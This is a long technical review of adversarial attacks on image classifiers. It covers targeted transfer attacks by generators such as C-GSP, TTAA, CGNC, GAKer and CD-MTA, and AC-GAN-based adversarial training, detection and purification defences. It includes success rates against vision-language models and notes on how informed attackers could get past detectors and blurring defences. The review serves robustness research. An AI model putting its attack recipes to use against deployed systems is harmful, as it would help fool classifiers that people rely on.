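Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, consider targeted success a more meaningful measure of an attack than untargeted success. Their example is an ImageNet classifier that labels a German shepherd a Doberman, an error that may not mean much. They used random targets for 1,000 ImageNet images but untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have few closely related classes. The longer AI-GAN paper cites this argument as a reason to focus on targeted attacks.

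Such errors are common. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) made adversarial examples on one network and studied the wrong labels that other networks gave them. About 71% of these labels were among the top five predictions for the unaltered image. When the image showed a dog or other canine, the wrong label was another canine 84.6% of the time. Canines make up 130 of the 1,000 classes, so wrong labels chosen at random would be canines about 13% of the time. These figures are for examples transferred between networks and may differ when the attacker knows the network under attack.

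A chosen target also helps to distinguish a real attack from mere damage to the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tests both targeted and untargeted attacks, partly because heavy distortion can cause some error but rarely a particular one. However, the targeted test can be too strict to rank attacks. With a perturbation bound of 4/255, most attacks had almost no targeted success on another model.

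Some goals fall between causing any error and hitting a chosen class. An evaluator could count only errors that leave a group of related classes, which would exclude most of the canine errors that Ozbulak and colleagues found. *Security Matters* mentions attacks that push the true class out of the victim's top $k$ guesses. This is harder than causing any single error, but with $k = 5$ an attack could still succeed by ranking five other breeds above the German shepherd. The right goal depends on the harm an error would cause, since misreading a road sign matters more than confusing two brown dogs.

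For a defence, the untargeted test is stricter, because the defence has to prevent every wrong label and not just one. Let $s$ be the success rate with a random wrong target, and $u$ the share of images for which at least one target works. Each of those images has between 1 and $K-1$ working targets, so

$$s \leq u \leq (K-1)\,s$$

With $K$ classes, the untargeted success rate $u$ equals the targeted rate $s$ if every vulnerable image can be misclassified as any of the wrong classes, and is $K-1$ times as large if each can be misclassified as only one. A targeted rate of 5% with ten classes is therefore compatible with an untargeted rate anywhere from 5% to 45%. With 1,000 classes, the untargeted rate could be as high as 99.9% even if the targeted rate is only 0.1%.

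FGSM's results on ImageNet come close to this extreme. Tests with random targets alone would suggest that the undefended classifier resists 98% of attacks, yet FGSM could make it mislabel every image.

Song and colleagues used targeted attacks on adversarially trained classifiers to see how success varied between pairs of classes. Their attacks on certified classifiers were untargeted. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying both targeted and untargeted attacks on any defence, and counting it as broken on an image if any attack succeeds. For a ten-class classifier, a thorough test would run one untargeted and nine targeted attacks on each image.

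## Targeted attacks on classifiers the attacker cannot inspect

The attacks below craft adversarial examples against a surrogate model and rely on them transferring to the victim. Unlike AdvGAN's dynamic distillation, they do not query the victim. Most use a generator that perturbs existing photographs within a max-norm bound of 16/255, four times the typical bound for ImageNet. Their success rates measure only how often the victim outputs the target class, not whether people still see the source class.

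None of these generators is based on the AC-GAN. Most have no discriminator and share with the AC-GAN only the idea of giving the generator a target class. The most similar is TTAA, which has a "label discriminator".

### Why the target class rarely transfers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, made adversarial examples using one ImageNet classifier and tested them on four others. They used 100 photographs that all five classifiers labelled correctly, and chose targets far in meaning from the true class. The other classifiers mislabelled 61% to 95% of the untargeted examples. Targeted examples always worked on the classifier used to make them, but the others gave the target label only 0% to 4% of the time, and larger perturbations did not raise that rate.

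A targeted example has to do two things to a second classifier $f_2$, which the rate of targeted transfer combines:

$$P(f_2(x') = t) = P(f_2(x') \neq y) \times P(f_2(x') = t \mid f_2(x') \neq y)$$

The first factor is how often the second classifier errs, and the second is how often that error is the one the attacker chose. Liu and colleagues' test on Clarifai's image-recognition service gives a rough estimate of both. Of the targeted examples made on a single surrogate, 57% got labels unrelated to the true class, but only 2% got labels close to the target, so about one error in 28 was the intended one. Clarifai uses its own set of labels, so Liu and colleagues had to judge closeness by eye.

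They also mapped each classifier's labels across a flat slice through the space of possible images, centred on one photograph. The borders of the true class were nearly the same for every classifier, which helps explain why untargeted examples transfer. Farther out, the classifiers gave different labels, and none gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the whole slice. A perturbation that produces the target label on one classifier can therefore produce a different label on another. This fits Ozbulak and colleagues' finding that a second classifier's wrong label is usually one it already ranked highly for the unaltered image.

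The gap between untargeted and targeted transfer rates seems smaller with fewer classes. On CIFAR-10, *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) tested examples from one surrogate on 100 other models and found average transfer rates of 36% for untargeted attacks and 23% for targeted ones.

One remedy is to attack several surrogates at once. When Liu and colleagues used four classifiers as surrogates, a fifth gave the target label for 11% to 46% of the images, depending on which one was the fifth. On Clarifai, 76% of these examples received labels unrelated to the image and 18% received labels close to the target, so about one error in four was now close to the intended one. Using more surrogates mainly increased this share.

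### Why generators can transfer better

A gradient attack fits each perturbation to one image and one surrogate, whereas a generator trains on many thousands of images and so has to learn patterns that work on most of them.

In *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) tested how classifiers respond to perturbations without the photographs. They scaled perturbations from their generator, C-GSP, to the full range of pixel values and fed them to classifiers that had not been used in training. These classifiers gave the target class an average probability of 0.35 to 0.46, compared with below 0.01 for perturbations from a gradient attack.

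The generator's perturbations therefore work partly by adding recognisable features of the target class. These features help the perturbations transfer to other classifiers, but they also bring the altered image closer to actually depicting that class.

A generator can still overfit to its surrogate, because it learns about the target class only through that model. Generators trained on the same surrogate can learn quite different things about a class, depending on the information they receive.

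### Target labels as input: GAP++, CAG and C-GSP

GAP++ and CAG are early generators that take the target label as an input. Mao and colleagues listed the attacks by Song and colleagues and by Tsai as related work, but based GAP++ on a conditional GAN that generates an image from another image and text. They left the poor transfer of GAP++ for later work.

CAG (Phan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) learns an extra image-sized layer of numbers for each class. The generator receives the photograph, the layers for its true class and the target class, and a heat map of the regions that matter most to a classifier. For all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the layers take up 192 MB and the generator 30 MB, whereas 1,000 separate generators would take up about 30 GB.

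Phan and colleagues also deleted random parts of each perturbation during training, so that the attack could not depend on a few pixels. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 as the surrogate, this raised the average success rate against five other classifiers from 83.8% to 89.2%.

On ImageNet, CAG trained on three surrogates together and succeeded on 93.4% of images against three other classifiers, with targets drawn from all 1,000 classes. However, each of those classifiers was a deeper version of one of the surrogates, such as a ResNet-34 for a ResNet-18 surrogate. CAG also fixes the $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation, whereas the later attacks limit its max norm, so their success rates are not comparable.

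C-GSP turns the target label into an embedding, a short list of numbers, and copies this embedding to every position in the generator's map of image features. A tanh function keeps the perturbation within the bound. Song and colleagues used the same function to limit the noise they added to generated images.

Training minimises the surrogate's cross-entropy for the target class. Yang and colleagues also smooth the perturbation at every step to improve transfer to adversarially trained classifiers.

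A single C-GSP generator covers eight target classes. It was trained with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation bound of 16/255. The table compares its average targeted success rates with those of the gradient attack Logit and of CD-AP, an earlier attack that needs a separate generator for each target.

| Attack | Generators | Six ordinary classifiers | Three adversarially trained classifiers |
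|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | None | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| CD-AP | 8 | 45.1% | 1.6% |
| CD-AP, smoothed after training | 8 | 22.6% | 5.1% |
| C-GSP | 1 | 51.1% | 36.4% |

CD-AP's success on ordinary classifiers fell by half when its perturbations were smoothed only after training. C-GSP's generator trained with the smoothing in place and could adapt to it, which probably explains much of C-GSP's lead on the adversarially trained classifiers.

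A single C-GSP generator becomes less effective as the number of targets grows. To cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Yang and colleagues trained 20 generators with 50 targets each. They assigned dissimilar classes to each generator because similar targets interfered with one another during training. The generators' success rate averaged 29.1% across the six ordinary classifiers, while no gradient attack in the test exceeded 4.7% on any of them.

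C-GSP also worked for impersonation in face recognition, where the target is a particular person. With one model as the surrogate, it succeeded in 52.2% to 83.5% of attempts against four others, compared with 21.2% to 44.3% for a gradient attack.

### TTAA and its label discriminator

In *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a separate generator for each target class, so the generators in their method, TTAA, need no label input. Each generator learns about its target class through comparisons between its perturbed images and real photographs of that class.

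The label discriminator $D_{\text{label}}$ is a classifier trained in advance, which also serves as the surrogate. It gives class probabilities for the perturbed image $x'$ and for a real image $x_t$ of the target class. A small second network, the feature discriminator $D_{\text{feat}}$, receives features from a middle layer of the label discriminator. It learns to tell the features $r_t$ of real target images from the features $r'$ of perturbed ones. The generator minimises

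$$\text{KL}\big[D_{\text{label}}(x'), D_{\text{label}}(x_t)\big] + \text{KL}\big[D_{\text{label}}(x_t), D_{\text{label}}(x')\big] - \log D_{\text{feat}}(r')$$

The first two terms are low when the surrogate gives both images similar class probabilities. The last term is low when the feature discriminator classifies the perturbed image's features as those of the target class.

The layout resembles an AC-GAN's, in which the network that predicts the class shares layers with the one that classifies images as real or fake. But an AC-GAN trains its class head alongside the generator, whereas TTAA keeps its label discriminator frozen. The label discriminator has the same role as the victim $f$ in AdvGAN. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021), which introduced the earlier attack TTP, had already used "discriminator" for a pretrained classifier. Wang, Yang and colleagues cite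 neither AdvGAN nor the AC-GAN.

An attacker can use an AC-GAN's class head to preserve an image's source class, but both of TTAA's discriminators push the image towards the target class, so only the perturbation bound preserves the source class.

The feature discriminator is the part that trains as in a GAN. Adding it to the label loss clearly improved transfer in three tests, and randomly dropping parts of the perturbation during training improved transfer further.

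The main experiment used three targets (great grey owl, goose and French bulldog) and a bound of 16/255. The table gives the average success rate on six classifiers other than the surrogate, calculated from the separate results. DRA has the highest average of the non-generator attacks.

| Surrogate | TTAA | TTP | DRA with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 76.0% | 36.9% | 77.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.1% | 67.8% | 71.1% |
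| DenseNet-121 | 70.7% | 60.4% | 68.4% |

TTAA was clearly better than TTP, but its lead over DRA was less consistent. The paper highlights a success rate of 95.1% for transfer from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121. TTAA reached only 31.7% from VGG-19 to SqueezeNet, a much smaller network, compared with 75.0% for DRA. The tests used only three target classes, so these rates may not hold for others.

### CGNC: describing the target in words

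*CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) replaces a class label such as "number 150", which carries no information about what the class looks like, with a phrase such as "a photo of a sea lion". CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, turns the phrase into 512 numbers. The generator in the paper's method, CGNC, combines a shortened version of these numbers with the image features, much as C-GSP does with its embedding. It also uses all 512 numbers in cross-attention layers, which add information from the text to the image features.

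The table shows targeted success for eight target classes, with a ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a perturbation bound of 16/255. The two middle columns give results for simplified versions of CGNC.

| Victim | C-GSP | CGNC with plain labels, no cross-attention | CGNC with text, no cross-attention | Full CGNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 37.70% | 47.44% | 49.73% | 53.39% |
| GoogLeNet | 41.70% | 51.09% | 54.29% | 62.23% |
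| VGG-16 | 45.90% | 56.55% | 56.64% | 63.36% |

Replacing plain labels with text added only 0.1 to 3.2 points. Cross-attention added another 3.7 to 7.9 points, but Fang and colleagues did not test it with plain labels, so it is unclear how much of this gain depends on the text. Without text or cross-attention, CGNC still beat C-GSP by about ten points, perhaps because it also trains on altered copies of each image.

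The paper's headline gain of 21.46 points over C-GSP on DenseNet-121 is doubtful because the C-GSP figure matches the one Yang and colleagues reported for a different network, DenseNet-201.

CGNC seems to handle more targets per generator than C-GSP. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, five CGNC generators with 200 targets each performed about as well as 20 C-GSP generators with 50 each. An attacker interested in one class can also train CGNC for a few more epochs on that target alone, while randomly masking parts of the perturbation. For attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to ResNet-152, this extra training raised average success over the eight targets from 42.48% to 62.00%.

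### GAKer: showing the generator an example

Labels and phrases work poorly for classes that were not targets in training. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Any Target Can be Offense*, replaced them with an example image of the target. Their attack, GAKer, passes the example $x_t$ through the surrogate without its final layer and feeds the resulting features into the generator. With $\phi$ for this cut-down surrogate and $\delta$ for the perturbation, training minimises

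$$\big(1 - \cos[\phi(x + \delta), \phi(x_t)]\big) + 0.5\,\big(1 - \cos[\phi(\delta), \phi(x_t)]\big)$$

The loss is low when the altered image and the perturbation by itself both have features like those of the example. The loss contains no class label, so the attacker can later supply an example of a new class.

Sun and colleagues trained GAKer on 200 ImageNet classes and used the other 800 as unseen targets. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation bound of 16/255, the attack succeeded against DenseNet-121 82.0% of the time for trained targets and 23.8% for unseen ones. Training on 500 classes instead of 200 did not help much.

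The attack was also tested on Qwen-VL and LLaVA, two models that answer questions about images. When asked whether an altered image contained the unseen target class, Qwen-VL answered yes 52.6% of the time and LLaVA 56.5%, compared with 8.2% and 7.0% for unaltered images. This is an easier test than classification, because a model can answer yes for both the target and the source class. Qwen-VL failed to recognise the source class in only 33.8% of the altered images, so it must often have reported both.

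### CD-MTA: matching features by position

*Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi, 2025) argued that GAKer still depends too much on classes because it uses features from the surrogate's late layers. The surrogate had also been trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the 800 "unseen" classes were new only to the generator.

The CD-MTA attack also takes an example image, but its generator has its own encoder for that image and does not need the surrogate after training. The loss compares the altered image with the example at a middle layer of the surrogate. Features there still form a 14 × 14 map of the image, so the generator has to match the example's features at each position. Earlier and later layers worked less well.

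Gonçalves and colleagues used the same 200 training classes and the same bound as Sun and colleagues. The table shows how often targeted attacks succeeded on the 800 unseen classes, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. ViT and DeiT are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. The other victims are convolutional networks, like the surrogate.

| Victim | C-GSP | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
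|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.14% | 1.66% | 23.05% | 56.90% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.06% | 2.09% | 23.80% | 34.64% |
| VGG-19 | 0.15% | 1.84% | 26.02% | 33.40% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.04% | 0.42% | 5.85% | 7.04% |
| ViT | 0.05% | 0.34% | 1.44% | 8.87% |
| DeiT | 0.06% | 0.23% | 4.99% | 15.09% |

CGNC's low rates are surprising, since CLIP can describe classes that the generator never saw in training. A further test by Gonçalves and colleagues, which targeted only unseen classes, suggests overfitting. About 30% of the wrong labels caused by CGNC and GAKer were among the 200 training classes, compared with about 20% for random noise and for CD-MTA. The training classes make up 20% of ImageNet's classes, so CGNC and GAKer were still partly pushing images toward the classes they were trained to target.

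The stricter test used victim classifiers trained on other image sets, with classes that neither the generator nor the surrogate had been trained on. CD-MTA had success rates of 4.8% to 21.1% against classifiers of bird species, aircraft and cars, while the other attacks stayed below 2%.

CD-MTA's results on simpler image sets are less convincing. These sets have ten classes, so chance alone gives about 10%. CD-MTA scored 9.0% to 13.1% on CIFAR-10 and 5.8% to 6.7% on STL-10. It was clearly above chance only on SVHN, where it scored 15.7% to 19.3%.

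Before CD-MTA, *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) described a targeted attack for surrogates and victims with no classes in common.

### Generators compared with newer gradient attacks

The very low success rates for gradient attacks in the C-GSP and CGNC papers depend partly on which surrogate and victim classifiers were used. SU, a newer gradient attack, reached at most 16.2% in Fang and colleagues' tests on ordinary classifiers other than the surrogates, but it often matched the generators in Sun and colleagues' tests, which used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives targeted success rates for the 200 trained classes. ESMA is another generator that takes a target label.

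| Victim | SU | C-GSP | ESMA | GAKer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 83.15% | 55.68% | 83.22% | 83.36% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.15% | 64.59% | 82.54% | 81.95% |
| VGG-19 | 75.60% | 52.09% | 81.98% | 82.20% |
| Inception-v3 | 14.95% | 24.09% | 40.14% | 34.27% |
| ViT | 8.15% | 16.36% | 28.01% | 20.84% |
| DeiT | 21.80% | 29.35% | 55.45% | 50.31% |

SU beat C-GSP on the first three victim models. The better generators were clearly ahead only on the last three, which differ more from the surrogate. Using example images gave GAKer no clear advantage over ESMA, which uses labels, on these classes, so the main benefit of the images is that they allow new targets.

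Researchers disagree about which approach is ahead. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) states that generators achieve the best targeted transfer, but that they need a lot of data and must be retrained for each label. *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) also attributes generators' popularity to better transfer.

*S4ST* (2024) describes a gradient attack that rescales the image as it runs and needs no generator or training data. The attack succeeded on over 80% of images. M3D, an improved version of TTP, succeeded on 60% after ten hours of training on a single target.

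The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) finds that targeted attacks on a surrogate's intermediate features consistently transfer better than attacks on its final outputs. This supports using middle layers, as TTAA and CD-MTA do. In the review's comparison of generators, TTP did better on victims whose architecture resembled the surrogate's.

### Vision transformers and adversarially trained classifiers

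With a convolutional surrogate, the best success rates against vision transformers depend on how many targets the attack has to cover. In Sun and colleagues' test with ten trained targets, the best rates were 44.1% on ViT, from TTP with a separate generator for each target, and 62.0% on DeiT, from GAKer. With 200 targets and one generator, ESMA had the best rates, 28.0% on ViT and 55.5% on DeiT. For unseen ImageNet classes, CD-MTA's best rates were 10.8% on ViT and 15.1% on DeiT.

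Results on adversarially trained classifiers vary even more, largely because the defences differ. GAKer's success rate against four such Inception networks was 23.7% to 35.7% for target classes it had been trained on. At least some of these networks had ensemble adversarial training, which is a weaker defence than PGD training.

TTAA reached 75.4% on an adversarially trained DenseNet-121, about six points below its rate on the ordinary version. The paper doesn't describe the adversarial training, but such a small drop suggests that the defence was weak.

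Gonçalves and colleagues tested two ResNet-50s with different adversarial training. CD-MTA's best success rate was 13.7% on the one trained to resist changes with a small $\ell_2$ norm, but only 0.56% on the one trained to resist changes with a small max norm. The second defence matches the attack best, because the attack's changes are also limited by max norm. GAKer and CGNC stayed at or below 0.13%, close to the 0.1% expected by chance with 1,000 classes. All the targets were classes the generators had not seen in training, and a generator trained on the attacker's chosen target might do better.

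## AC-GANs in defence: training on their examples and detecting attacks

A defender can also use an AC-GAN. The misclassified images that the search finds can serve as extra training data, and the AC-GAN's class head can check whether an image fits the class that the classifier gave it.

### Adversarial training on AC-GAN images

Dingeto and Kim (2023), in *Universal Adversarial Training Using Auxiliary Conditional Generative Model-Based Adversarial Attack Generation*, argued that a classifier trained on PGD examples learns to resist only similar attacks. They expected AC-GAN images to cover more of what an attacker might try, and changed the usual training objective to

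$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max L(\theta, x_g, y) \right]$$

where $x_g$ is an adversarial image from the AC-GAN. The objective has no bound $\varepsilon$, so only the generator prevents the inner maximum from choosing an image of another class. The training labels are therefore correct only if the generator drew the class it was asked for.

To make the images, Dingeto and Kim ran Song and colleagues' latent search against a small classifier for every pair of source and target classes. They kept the loss terms for the target class and the class head, but removed $\mathcal{L}_1$, which holds the latent vector near its starting point, because they thought it made the images less varied. They also added D2D-CE, the loss from ReACGAN that compares images within a batch. Kang and colleagues designed that loss for training an AC-GAN, and Dingeto and Kim do not explain how it works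 in a search where the generator stays fixed.

Finally, they used mixup, which blends random pairs of training images and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1 - \lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1 - \lambda) y_j$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$, a 3 and a 7 become a blurred image with the label "70% 3, 30% 7".

The table gives accuracy on MNIST. SPSA estimates gradients from random changes to the image, BIM repeats FGSM in small steps, and MIM adds momentum to those steps.

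| Test images | PGD training | Song and colleagues' images | Changed losses | Changed losses and mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| PGD | 99.9% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| FGSM | 98.8% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| AC-GAN search | 91.1% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| SPSA | 76.9% | 90.3% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| MIM | 50.0% | 92.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| BIM | 75.5% | 89.5% | 92.9% | 98.5% |

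The paper reports an average accuracy of 97.48% on MNIST, although the last column averages 98.1%. On CelebA, the reported average of 94.02% covers unaltered faces and only three attacks: SPSA (91.7%), MIM (94.5%) and BIM (93.1%). The PGD-trained classifier scored 50.2% to 70.5% on the same attacks.

Mixup accounts for much of the improvement over Song and colleagues' original images. On MNIST, the changed losses raised the average by about 0.5 points and mixup by another 2.1. On CelebA, each added about 1.8 points. Dingeto and Kim did not test mixup without AC-GAN images.

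### Did the tests adapt to the defence?

The paper describes no attack designed with the defence in mind, and it does not specify whether the attacks ran against each defended classifier or only against the undefended one. Some results suggest they ran only against the undefended one. The final model scored 99.8% under SPSA and 98.4% on unaltered images, but an attack should not raise a classifier's accuracy.

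The PGD-trained classifier's results are also odd, because its accuracy was 75.5% under BIM but 99.9% under PGD, and the two attacks are almost the same apart from PGD's random start. If the attack images were made using another classifier, the tests measured transfer and provide little evidence about how the defended model would perform against an attacker who targets it directly.

The AC-GAN row has a further problem, because the defended classifiers had trained on the same kind of image. Dingeto and Kim also don't report having people label their images. In Song and colleagues' tests, people no longer saw the source digit in about 15% of the MNIST images. If Dingeto and Kim's images had this fault at a similar rate, a classifier that gave the source label 99.1% of the time had learned some wrong labels. The fault may have been rarer in their images, since their search had to fool only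 an undefended classifier.

### The effect on unaltered images

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, also trained classifiers on images from Song and colleagues' search. The classifiers became much better at recognising such images but slightly worse on unaltered ones.

| Image set | Unaltered, before | Unaltered, after | AC-GAN images, before | AC-GAN images, after |
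|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 12.8% | 84.5% |
| SVHN | 97.8% | 96.4% | 14.9% | 86.4% |
| CelebA | 98.0% | 96.9% | 16.2% | 85.9% |

Poursaeed and colleagues blame the image quality, which they say suffers when the victim and the class head have to assign different labels to an image. In a plot of image features, the AC-GAN faces cluster separately from real faces, which supports this explanation. Wrong labels could also have contributed.

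This finding is compatible with Dingeto and Kim's averages, which mostly measure accuracy under attack. The two papers agree on CelebA where they measure the same thing. In Dingeto and Kim's tests, training on Song and colleagues' original images lowered accuracy on unaltered faces from 96.4% to 91.2%. Their changed losses raised it to 94.2%, and mixup raised it to 96.8%.

The papers differ on MNIST, where Dingeto and Kim report that accuracy rose from 97.1% to 98.5%. However, the 97.1% comes from their small classifier, and the retrained ones seem to have used Mądry and colleagues' architecture, so the change of architecture may explain the gain. Dingeto and Kim also found that accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 98.9% to 98.4% as they added more generated images, which fits Poursaeed and colleagues' result.

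### Training on StyleGAN images instead

Poursaeed and colleagues' alternative uses StyleGAN, which has separate inputs for broad features, such as the camera angle in a bedroom scene, and for fine detail. Their attack starts from an ordinary generated image and adjusts either set of inputs $s$ in small steps:

$$s^{k+1} = s^k - \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_s L(G(s^k), t))$$

Even for untargeted attacks, they set $t$ to the class to which the victim model assigns the lowest probability, because this worked better than moving away from the true class. For training, they kept only images that fooled the victim within ten steps, since longer searches can produce unrealistic images. The majority label from Mechanical Turk workers matched the intended true class for 99.2% of 4,800 adversarial images.

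Training on these images slightly raised accuracy on unaltered ones, from 88.9% to 89.5% on LSUN, a set of scene photographs, and from 95.7% to 96.2% on high-resolution CelebA faces. The next table gives accuracy on LSUN under PGD and under attacks that bend the image, recolour it or limit the change by a measure of perceived similarity.

| Training | StyleGAN attack | PGD | Bending | Recolouring | Perceptual |
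|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN images | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| PGD examples | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| Perceptual attack | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |

The StyleGAN-trained classifier beat the PGD-trained one on three of the last four attacks, none of which it had trained on, but it was still wrong about half the time or more on each. Its advantage over the classifier trained on the perceptual attack was small, except on recoloured images and the attack it was trained on.

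### Why a perturbation bound does not cover generated images

A certificate covers a generated image only if that image lies within $\varepsilon$ of a certified one. For pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 in the max norm. If even one pixel is white in one image and black in the other, their distance is 1, so a certificate for one 3 does not cover another 3 in slightly different handwriting.

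Some defences can also certify the generated image, but this proves only that the label is stable, not that it is correct. If the victim labels a generated 3 as "7", the certificate may prove that the victim labels every nearby image "7" too. Adversarial training offers no proof of stability even within the bound, and it doesn't guarantee a correct label for the generated image either. Because neither kind of defence guarantees a correct label, the latent search could succeed against both.

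Poursaeed and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, a certified defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. Its accuracy fell from 63.1% on clean images to 37.8% when the attack changed StyleGAN's fine detail, and to 21.7% when the attack changed broader features.

### Detecting a mismatch between image and label

Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, left the victim unchanged and used an AC-GAN to check its answers. They trained the AC-GAN on clean images only, so the detector needs no examples of attacks. For an image $x$ that the victim assigns to class $\hat{c}$, it computes three statistics:

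$$S_R = D(x), \qquad S_C = c(\hat{c} \mid x), \qquad S_g = \min_z \|x - G(z, \hat{c})\|_2^2$$

$S_R$ is the discriminator's probability that the image is real, and $S_C$ is the probability the class head assigns to the label the victim model predicts. $S_g$ is the distance between the image and the closest match the generator can produce for that label. An attack should lower $S_R$ and $S_C$ and raise $S_g$.

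Suppose a perturbation makes the victim classify a 6 as a 7. People still see a 6, and so should the class head, unless the perturbation also transfers to it. The generator, asked for a 7, cannot draw anything close to the image. If the discriminator gives the image a 40% chance of being real and the class head gives "7" a 2% chance, the detector's main score is

$$\log S_R + \log S_C = \log 0.4 + \log 0.02 = -4.8$$

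A genuine 7 with probabilities of 60% and 98% scores −0.5. The defender sets a threshold between such scores based on how many false alarms they will accept.

A targeted attack has to change the victim model's prediction while keeping the source class visible, and the detector checks for this mismatch. Untargeted attacks could be harder to detect because they often end in a class similar to the source, to which the class head may already give some probability. Wang and colleagues tested only targeted attacks with random targets.

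They measured the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, for false-alarm rates up to 20%. Dividing that area by 0.2 gives the average detection rate over this range, shown below. Random guessing would average 10%. A high-confidence attack continues until the target class's probability exceeds 90%.

| Image set | Attack | Discriminator and class head | Generator only | GAN without class labels |
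|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner, high confidence | 96% | 76% | 49% |
| | Carlini and Wagner, low confidence | 99% | 76% | 50% |
| | FGSM | 93% | 81% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner, high confidence | 94% | 9% | 29% |
| | Carlini and Wagner, low confidence | 95% | 13% | 28% |
| | FGSM | 91% | 10% | 28% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner, high confidence | 77% | not tested | 29% |
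| | Carlini and Wagner, low confidence | 79% | not tested | 26% |
| | FGSM | 75% | not tested | 33% |

The last column suggests that the detector depends on the class label, because the perturbations are usually too small for an ordinary GAN to detect. The generator was useless on CIFAR-10, where it could not reproduce even clean photographs. It was also slow, taking 12.9 seconds per image compared with 0.002 seconds for the discriminator and class head.

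The class head can also help recover the correct label. For the high-confidence attacks that the detector caught on CIFAR-10, the head's highest-ranked class other than the victim's label was correct about 84% of the time.

These attackers knew the victim but not the detector. Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew both and included the detector's scores in the attack's loss. (The printed loss has the wrong sign for those scores, since minimising it would make the image easier to detect.) With no limit on the perturbation, this attacker got all 1,000 CIFAR-10 images tested assigned to the target class without detection, but needed larger changes and more steps than an attack on the victim alone.

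AI-GAN's generator already trains towards much the same goals, but Wang and colleagues did not test it.

### Would an image drawn from an AC-GAN pass?

Wang and colleagues did not test generated images either, but the three statistics suggest that such images could be detected. Suppose an AC-GAN generates a 3 that the victim classifies as a 7. The discriminator may accept it, because the generator was trained to make realistic images. The class head should still classify it as a 3, and a generator given the label "7" should reproduce it poorly. Even if the discriminator gives the image a 95% probability of being real, a 2% probability for "7" gives a score of −4.0, far below that of a genuine 7.

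Song and colleagues' class-head penalty would make detection even easier. Their transfer results also suggest that most such images would fail the test. The images made without added noise rarely fooled ordinary MNIST classifiers, and they would probably fool a class head trained on clean digits about as rarely.

An attacker who knew about the detector could reverse the penalty and search for images that the class head also assigns to "7". People would have to label those images to determine how many still look like a 3.

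### Defences against unrestricted and unseen attacks in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work relies on purification, in which a generative model cleans an image before the victim model classifies it. DiffPure, the best-known version, adds noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and any small perturbation. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) found that purification generalised better to unseen types of perturbation, while adversarial training mainly resisted the type used in training. Adversarial training generalised better to different attacks with the same type of bound.

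Purification works much less well on generated images. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, tested four earlier purifiers on images from AdvDiff, the diffusion attack. After purification, the victim's accuracy was only 22% to 27% on CIFAR-10 and 25% to 27% on ImageNet. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) reports that AdvDiff's success rate rose after DiffPure.

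Dai and colleagues attribute the problem to the purifier and the attack using the same diffusion model, so that the purifier changes the model's images very little. The same reasoning suggests that a purifier built on an AC-GAN would change little in an image generated by that AC-GAN.

Their own defence blurs the image and then restores the detail with a different diffusion model, one trained to sharpen images. It raised accuracy on AdvDiff's images to 38% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. These were the best results in the comparison, but the defence kept 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a standard set of small-perturbation attacks.

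The tests with an informed attacker were also weak. The code for the blurring step blocks gradients, so the attack used only the diffusion model's gradients. A blur is a weighted average of nearby pixels, so an attacker could easily write a version that passes gradients.

Attacks that alter photographs with a diffusion model show a similar pattern. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made untargeted examples on a surrogate and tested them on four older adversarially trained networks. Five diffusion attacks succeeded 42% to 63% of the time on average, compared with 21% and 29% for two pixel attacks. On the surrogate, purification lowered the pixel attacks' success rates by 45 to 50 percentage points, but the diffusion attacks' rates by only 6 to 18.

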